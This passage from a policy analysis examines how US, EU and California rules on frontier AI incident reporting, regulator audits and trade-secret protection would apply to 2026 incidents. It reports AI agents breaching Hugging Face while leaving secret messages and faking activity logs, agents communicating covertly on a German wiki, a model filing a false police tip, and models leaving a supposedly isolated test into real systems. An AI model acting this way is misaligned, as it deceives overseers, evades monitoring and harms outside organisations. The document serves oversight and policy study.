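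Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and counted more than 17,000 automated actions, the broadcaster KQED reported. OpenAI voluntarily announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena checked the event against the definition that the three states share. Nobody died or was injured, which leaves only the category for deceptive models. They found its first condition uncertain, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The second was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the third, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet, because the damage was small.

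Later evidence strengthens the case on deception. In late August, METR and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 700 agents had joined the attack. The third condition may also be met despite the small damage, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what could happen and specifically includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

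California's officials had already decided otherwise. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, that bill had a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

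In Europe, whether the attack had to be reported depends largely on which model did the damage. The duty to report applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI (2026) described its unreleased model as a research prototype it never meant to release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI might still have had to report that model's part in the attack.

The BIS rule had no category for incidents. But it applied to training runs rather than releases, so it would have covered the prototype if training it took more than 10^26 operations. If officials had then thought to ask OpenAI about the test, they could have done so.

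### Testing them on the false police tip

The second case did almost no harm. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune reported that October, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip.

None of the four sets of rules would clearly have required a report. The tip injured nobody, and the state definition covers deception of the developer, whereas the model misled the police. Haiku is also a small model, so it may fall below the compute thresholds.

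The dates in the table assume that OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach on July 21, the latest possible day.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal | Only if BIS asked; answer due in 30 days | Only if BIS asked, and if the company was covered |
| SB 53 | Arguable, though the state said no; due August 5 | No |
| RAISE, had it been in force | Arguable; due July 24 | No |
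| EU Code | Doubtful for an unreleased model; due July 26 as a cybersecurity breach | Probably not, without serious harm |

The true deadlines for the breach would have been earlier, since OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May.

The police tip exposes a weakness that a wider definition would not fix. Deadlines in California and New York start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company that notices nothing for two months and then reports within three days meets both deadlines. Each state's standard incident report must include the date of the incident but need not include the date of discovery, so officials may not learn of the delay. The states could add the discovery date to the form at no cost.

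The EU has the same problem. For two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another on a dormant German wiki, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5 and has filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). It is also unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, since the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm.

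### Vague definitions, too many reports and reports nobody reads

Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws for making companies judge too much before they report. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether catastrophic risk has risen, without the investigation that a report is meant to start. They would have companies report stolen weights and loss of control even when no harm follows, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures.

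Leaving the definitions to an agency can delay reporting for years. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gave American companies 72 hours to report serious cyberattacks, but Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies and attacks the law covers. In April 2024 the agency proposed definitions that would have applied to more than 300,000 organisations, many of which objected. It then missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule, so three and a half years after the law passed, nobody yet had to report under it. A legislature can avoid this delay by writing a workable first definition into the statute, so that the duty starts on a fixed date, and letting an agency revise the definition later.

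Wider definitions will produce more reports, many of them trivial. California's emergency office defended the narrow law on these grounds, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But few companies develop frontier AI. If five companies each reported ten minor incidents a month and an official spent an hour on each, the work would take 600 hours a year, about a third of one full-time job. Arnold and Llerena would keep the volume manageable by asking companies for a brief notice first and details later, and by letting them combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports. The police tip would fit well in a periodic report, as one line giving the date it was discovered.

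A company that monitors its models closely will find more to report than a careless one, and it should not suffer for that. The European Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, having opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Reporting alone is unlikely to hinder them, because it costs a few hundred thousand dollars a year for companies with revenues above $500 million, but compulsory audits or security standards could cost enough to do so.

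Better definitions achieve little if nobody reads the reports. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not their summaries on internal use. The law also lets the office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, but gives it no such permission for the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to understand, because the summaries are among the most likely places for a national security warning to appear. New York lets its office share both kinds of document with other agencies. It also charges large developers for the cost of running the system, which should help it pay for competent reviewers.

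It is also uncertain whether the reports are arriving. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's. If the office applies the same threshold to them, its first summary may leave out all three.

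## Demanding documents and checking what companies say

In a routine report, the company decides what to include. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that companies may withhold information about advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and may hesitate to report harm that would damage their reputations.

An honest company can also be mistaken. In 2026 Anthropic and an outside partner ran tests in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, dates the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic discovered them only in late July, after a competitor's disclosure led it to review its own records. If a regulator had asked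 in May whether the tests were isolated, Anthropic would probably have said yes in good faith.

A regulator therefore needs the power to ask follow-up questions and a separate power to check the answers against the company's models and machines.

### What the European AI Office can do

Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has given the European Commission the power to demand documents from AI companies and to check what they say, which it exercises through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as three powers designed to escalate, and fines back up all three.

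**Information (Article 91).** The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a formal request. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, according to the European Commission's official guide to the provision, *Article 91*. Refusing a request is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

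**Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough to judge whether a company complies, the office can examine the model itself. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or by other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Draft procedural rules extended this to model weights and the computers that run the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. With API access alone, an evaluator can test the product that customers use but cannot see how the company runs the model internally.

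**Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

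Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its substantive duties. The same maximum applies to giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply.

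The office used the first power quickly. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their stricter duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says more than 30 companies received the requests, but dates them September 1.

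The office also used its follow-up power as intended when it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and the three organisations that Claude had entered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, reports that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One reason it might not is that OpenAI never put its prototype on the market. The office can probably ask about the prototype anyway, since OpenAI sells other models in Europe and the answers may settle whether the law applies. It would have a weaker legal basis for evaluating the prototype or restricting its use. The only enforcement the Commission had made public by mid-October was information requests, so nobody yet knows how well the later steps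 work.

### What American law already allows

The United States has no federal statute written for this purpose, but it has two older laws that officials can use.

The first is the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports from AI companies. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains. The section also allows the government to take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records and premises. An official could use it to ask about an unreleased model, provided the information served national defence, a term whose definition Congress has repeatedly widened.

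The power is temporary, however. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act until September 2025. Any use since then depends on a further extension, or on a clause in section 705 that preserves the power to collect information for two years after the Act lapses. Using the power in peacetime has also been controversial. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 to survey companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans who own and work in them. An administration could use the section for an urgent inquiry, but a permanent inspection programme would need a firmer legal basis.

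The second is the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC opened an investigation of AI developers in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

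On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Testimony is useful because the questioner can follow up at once, and a witness under oath can be prosecuted for lying.

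*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. An outside evaluator may hold records that a developer cannot edit, which is a good reason to request them. But developers may share less with evaluators if they expect the government to collect what they share.

### Why consumer law fits safety poorly

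The FTC can act against a practice as unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test works for a chatbot that harms its users, but works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and has not yet done so. It is also hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach, because the immediate victim was a company and no consumer had used the prototype.

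The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has argued for a narrow reading. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected that other people's possible misuse of a general tool did not prove the injury the law requires. The FTC later cancelled the Rytr order under his leadership. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how Ferguson's public message changed after the Hugging Face breach. Ferguson now says that a company is responsible for what its agents do, and that "audit trails tell the real story". AI companies could quote his earlier dissent in their defence.

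Deception is easier to prove, because the FTC can compare what a company said about its safeguards with its internal records. But a deception claim is of little use against a company that promises little. The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires have the same weakness.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law. It can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates that order. Unlike the EU, the FTC has no express power to send experts to test a model.

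In October the administration's AI task force, which Ferguson helps to lead, announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. Congress has not passed a law requiring this of frontier developers. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on September 24 would partly fill that gap. Mills reported that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or up to $15 million for a single violation lasting 60 days.

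### Who should do the checking

Someone still has to examine the company's systems. Governments can send their own inspectors, license private auditors or let each company hire its own auditor.

Of the ways to check what a company says, government inspection depends least on the company itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Fees on the industry cover most of its budget, but the companies cannot choose their inspectors. The main obstacle to doing this in AI is finding enough people who can do the work, since the government competes for them with the companies it would inspect.

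Licensed private auditors could draw on more people and money, which is why Ball prefers them, as do Hadfield and Clark. But their schemes still let the developer choose its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient. An unlicensed auditor hired by the company has the same incentive and no official supervisor.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed this for some factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were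 usually higher. The assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut pollution. The same conflict of interest arises when an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, although the experiment changed several things at once and a model's safety is harder to measure than smoke.

A licence can offset this conflict if auditors fear losing it, but that works less well when there are few developers. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients. An honest but damaging report loses it one client. A false clean report keeps that client, but if officials repeat the audit they discover the lie, and the auditor loses its licence and all *n* clients. If officials repeat a share *p* of audits, honesty is the cheaper choice only when:

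*p* × *n* > 1

An auditor with 20 clients stays honest if officials repeat more than 5% of its audits. But if two auditors split five frontier developers, with three clients for one and two for the other, officials would have to repeat more than a third of the first auditor's audits and more than half of the second's, or more than two in five overall. The government would therefore still need a substantial inspection staff of its own.

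This calculation assumes, pessimistically, that every damaging report loses the client and, optimistically, that every repeat audit catches a lie. A simpler solution is for the supervisor to assign auditors, as in Gujarat, so that an auditor has no client to lose by being honest.

### The White House Accord

The United States is now trying the third method. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to four layers of control. Mascellino lists them as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

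The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the task force, the White House announced several:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

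The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the year's incidents. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check. An auditor who starts early could help improve a weak draft. But the standards are internal, so a company with low standards could pass an audit that a more careful company would fail.

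The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Existing law could make the Accord somewhat stronger. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to be able to enforce the commitments, and a company that publicly promised an independent audit but did not arrange one might have deceived its customers. Because the companies are competitors, their agreement to meet regularly to develop safety standards carries some risk of antitrust suits. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against such suits when they act under a voluntary agreement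 that the president has approved for national defence.

### Paper audits and impossible requests

Even an independent auditor can miss a problem by checking documents instead of systems. Claude's test instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access. An auditor who read them and checked that the company had a policy on isolated testing would have found everything in order, though trying to open a website on a test machine could have revealed the error in minutes. Documents are cheaper to examine than systems and easier to compare across companies, so auditors tend to come to rely on them. A good auditor uses documents to decide which parts of the system to test.

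Officials can also ask for too much. Suppose a regulator demands "all documents relating to safety" and receives a million pages. At 60 pages an hour, one person would need almost 17,000 hours to read them, or more than nine years of full-time work. Software can help search the pages, but the company has still spent months collecting them. An important page is also easy to miss, so a company with something to hide may prefer a broad request.

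The EU helps to prevent this by requiring each request to state its purpose and the information wanted. In the United States, a company that receives a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC to narrow it. Either regulator could also work in stages, first asking for a list of the internal tests a company ran in a given month, then for the complete logs of three tests chosen by officials. The company could not then submit only its best results, and officials would receive an amount of material they could read.

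### How to recognise a real audit

Five questions separate a real audit from a nominal one:

- **Scope:** Does the auditor examine the models and machines, including those the company uses only internally, against a standard that somebody else wrote?
- **Access:** Can the auditor choose what to inspect, run its own tests and interview engineers without a manager present?
- **Payment:** Who selects the auditor, sets the fee and can end the contract? A company can safely pay the bill if it controls none of these.
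- **Findings:** Does anyone outside the company receive the full report? Even a capable evaluator's published work can leave out the most important evidence, as when Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative in a November 2026 assessment.
- **Consequences:** Must the company fix what the auditor finds by a certain date, and can anyone penalise it for failing to?

The table applies these questions to an evaluation under the EU AI Act, to the licensing schemes of Ball and of Hadfield and Clark, and to the Accord.

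| Test | EU evaluation | Licensed private auditor | Accord auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risk | The private body's standards, under government supervision | Whether the company's own controls work |
| **Access** | API, source code and other technical means | Depends on the terms of the licence | Depends on the contract with the company |
| **Payment** | The Commission appoints the experts | The developer chooses among licensed bodies | The company chooses and pays |
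| **Findings** | Go to the Commission | Go to the private body, which the government supervises | Go to a committee of the company's board |
| **Consequences** | Required measures, recall or fines | The developer can lose its certification, and the auditor its licence | The committee sees that the company fixes problems |

The European evaluation does best on paper, but the Commission has not announced one. The Accord does worst, although a company could improve its own audit without waiting for a law. It could publish the contract, appoint the auditor for a fixed term of several years so that the auditor does not lose the job over a critical report, and let the auditor send the full findings to the Commerce Department's testing centre.

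## Protecting trade secrets in what government collects

An auditor's full findings and a regulator's files can include some of a company's most valuable information. Companies will resist handing it over unless they trust officials to keep it safe. But if companies can label anything a trade secret, the public will learn very little.

### What frontier developers keep secret

Model weights are the most valuable secret because they are the product of all the research and training. Training methods are also valuable, since one good idea can let a rival get the same result with less computing power. Developers also guard their data mixtures (the proportions of code, books, web pages and other material in the training data), which they choose through many expensive trials. They often keep the capabilities of their unreleased models secret to hide the size of their lead from rivals.

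A company loses money if a rival learns its training data mixture, but the leak usually endangers nobody else. Working instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers are dangerous to publish but worth little to a rival. Leaked model weights both cost the company money and endanger other people.

Some information that companies would rather not publish is not a trade secret. For example, the bare fact that a model failed a safety test does not become a trade secret just because it may embarrass the developer.

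Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety information: some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It helps to separate these reasons because they stop applying at different times. A software flaw is mostly safe to describe once users have installed the fix, whereas a training method remains commercially valuable until rivals discover it or find a better one.

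### Sorting information before collecting it

An official can sort each item with four questions, in this order:

1. Would it help the agency or the public judge a danger? If not, the agency should not collect it.
2. Would publishing it give real help to a rival or an attacker? If not, the company should publish it.
3. Can an official learn enough by examining it at the company? If so, the official should do that and take away only a written conclusion.
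4. Does the agency need its own copy, for example to compare companies or follow changes over time? If so, the company should report it in confidence.

Most documents need splitting up first, because one sensitive page does not make the whole file secret. The table shows how four items might be treated.

| Item | Publish | Report in confidence | Inspect at the company | Do not collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
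| **Safety policy** | Nearly all of it | Details that would help someone evade monitoring | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Dangerous-capability test** | The general result and how the company tested | Detailed scores and known weaknesses | Working attacks and the test questions | Unrelated product tests |
| **Training method** | Nothing, in most cases | The inspector's conclusion | Parts that affect safety | Everything else |
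| **Share of research done by AI** | The estimate, its range and its definition | The main measurements behind it | Raw training records | The research ideas themselves |

Publishing a safety policy raises few trade-secret concerns. CSET would also have companies publish the specification for how a model should behave, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic already do so without apparent harm to their businesses.

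Deciding whether to publish the results of a dangerous-capability test is harder, because publishing a result to warn the public may also draw criminals to the model. CSET says a government may want to keep a new capability secret while it prepares a response, but that too much secrecy would create mistrust between countries. Delaying publication for a fixed period is a reasonable compromise.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing test results with independent experts and other developers as well as officials. A developer would receive its rivals' results only if it reported its own. This condition would give companies a reason to take part, and the shared results would let each one check its own models for dangers that another had found.

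Kolt and colleagues would also have developers describe to the government the architecture, data and training techniques of current and upcoming training runs. This goes too far for routine reporting, because few agencies could use so much detail and the file would be a valuable target for theft. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the line between safety measures and valuable capabilities is blurred, since a technique for making a model behave as intended can be both. Inspection suits such cases. An official who wants to know whether training rewards a model for hiding its reasoning can read the relevant code with an engineer and write down the answer, but would need another visit to check the evidence again.

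If a rival learns what share of a company's research is done by AI, it still won't know much about how to raise its own share, though the figure may prompt it to try. The measurements behind the figure can reveal much more, such as how the company divides its computing power between stages of training.

### What American law protects

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the government. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance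 of privacy.

The exemption protects AI companies well, perhaps too well, because it applies even when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. Congress can also exempt a whole category of reports from disclosure, as it did for the cyber incident reports that companies will file under a 2022 law.

The exemption only permits an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act requires it to. A federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. A company cannot sue under the Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully. The Act does not bind state or foreign officials.

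The Constitution also bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and to use it in judging rivals' applications.

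The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as a trade secret, so disclosing or using that data could amount to a taking. From 1978 companies had notice in the law that the agency might disclose or use their data. Monsanto could not claim a taking of data it submitted after that, because it had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell pesticides. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto's remedy was money, and the Court did not forbid disclosure.

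A legislature should therefore decide who may see AI companies' reports before it collects them. But warning companies that their information may be disclosed may not be enough to protect a law in court. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients, even though the manufacturers knew the law's terms. A law that made developers publish a complete training recipe would invite the same challenge.

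### Forced publication and free speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government can fairly easily require a business to disclose facts about what it sells, if the facts are uncontroversial and the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

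Companies can challenge reporting duties on free-speech grounds, and confidentiality alone does not protect a duty from such a challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material, even though the state would have received those assessments only on request.

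In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, in part because xAI had described its secrets too generally. The ruling does not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it suggests that a company needs to identify the secret it would lose.

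SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgements. A developer's testing procedures are facts, but its assessment of catastrophic risk is partly an opinion on a disputed subject, so a requirement to disclose it is easier to challenge in court. Lawmakers can lower this legal risk by asking mainly for results, dates and procedures.

### Confidentiality in Europe and redaction in California

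Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential business information, including source code. Officials may request only data strictly necessary for their task. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticized the article for setting a high bar for regulators and a low one for companies, which can often obstruct access just by claiming that something is confidential. This is a real danger when outsiders request documents, but less of one when the AI Office does. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models expressly provide for the office to receive trade secrets, so a company cannot refuse a valid request just by calling the information a trade secret. It can still argue that the office does not strictly need the information, which could cause delay.

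California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

These are good rules with a gap in enforcement. Nobody in the state government automatically receives the unredacted text, so nobody checks whether a redaction was necessary unless the attorney general investigates.

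Reports that go directly to the state have stronger protection. Members of the public cannot obtain incident reports under California's Public Records Act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), notes that officials must consider the risks to the developer's trade secrets and to security before passing such a report to another agency.

### Keeping the files safe

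Hackers can steal information even when the law forbids officials to disclose it. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the emails of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS. In January 2024 intruders broke into a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that held chemical plants' security plans. The agency found no evidence that the intruders copied anything, but it warned the companies that the intruders might have seen their plans. A collection of AI developers' security reports would be at least as attractive to hackers.

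Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident revealed sensitive information.

Each additional copy raises the risk. Suppose that every office holding a file has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, and that the offices' chances are independent. If *n* offices keep it for *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is:

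1 − 0.98^(*n* × *t*)

Suppose, for illustration, that each office holding a file has a 2% chance of leaking it each year. One office that keeps the file for five years then has about a 10% chance of leaking it. If six offices keep it that long, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 45%. If all six delete it after a year, that chance falls to about 11%. The calculation shows why the EU's duty to delete data matters as much as limits on who receives it.

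An agency should keep the most sensitive files on computers with no internet connection, let only named officials read them, and record each time someone opens one. Those officials should have no financial stake in a developer. The agency can put summaries on its ordinary systems so other staff can still do their jobs.

Too little sharing is also dangerous, because the office that receives a report may not be the one that can act on it. CSET suggests a coordinating body, such as the Commerce Department's testing centre or BIS, that would pass a warning about a model's hacking capabilities to the Department of Homeland Security. Kolt and colleagues would let cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies receive reports in their fields directly. In either case, the agency that acts on a report usually needs the conclusion, and perhaps the evidence for it, but not the developer's whole submission.

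Allied governments need a warning for the same reason, but American criminal law does not bind their officials. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Any such agreement should forbid the recipient from passing the information on without the sender's consent, a rule that intelligence services already use. It should also specify how the recipient will answer freedom-of-information requests.

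### When companies redact too much

METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is a clear example of a company's secrecy limiting what outsiders can check. Over 11 weeks, from August to October, Anthropic gave METR internal training measurements, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR used these to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

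Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Governments would particularly want to see that analysis because it bears on how fast AI will improve next.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI is doubling the pace of research at one company, an account of how would be very valuable to the others, and could speed up the whole industry only weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. This is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but it does not explain why a regulator should not see it.

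METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. METR had kept the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

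METR accepts no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But it depends on developers for access and for free use of their models, which gives it some reason to avoid a public dispute over redactions.

The case for secrecy is weaker for Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa compared the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

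That number would have been useful to the public and almost useless to a rival. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The study assessed the risk of agents acting against their developers' wishes, and evidence on this is probably less useful to competitors than evidence on how to speed up research.

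Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for more openness before the assessment came out, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, she says, so they need to argue about the evidence to develop safety standards and cannot just trust one another's private judgements. If she is right, letting one trusted evaluator see everything is a poor substitute for publishing the evidence.

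### Who else should see the evidence

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026) gave one reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify.

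Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that good reasons for withholding material from the public do not rule out showing it privately to a committee.

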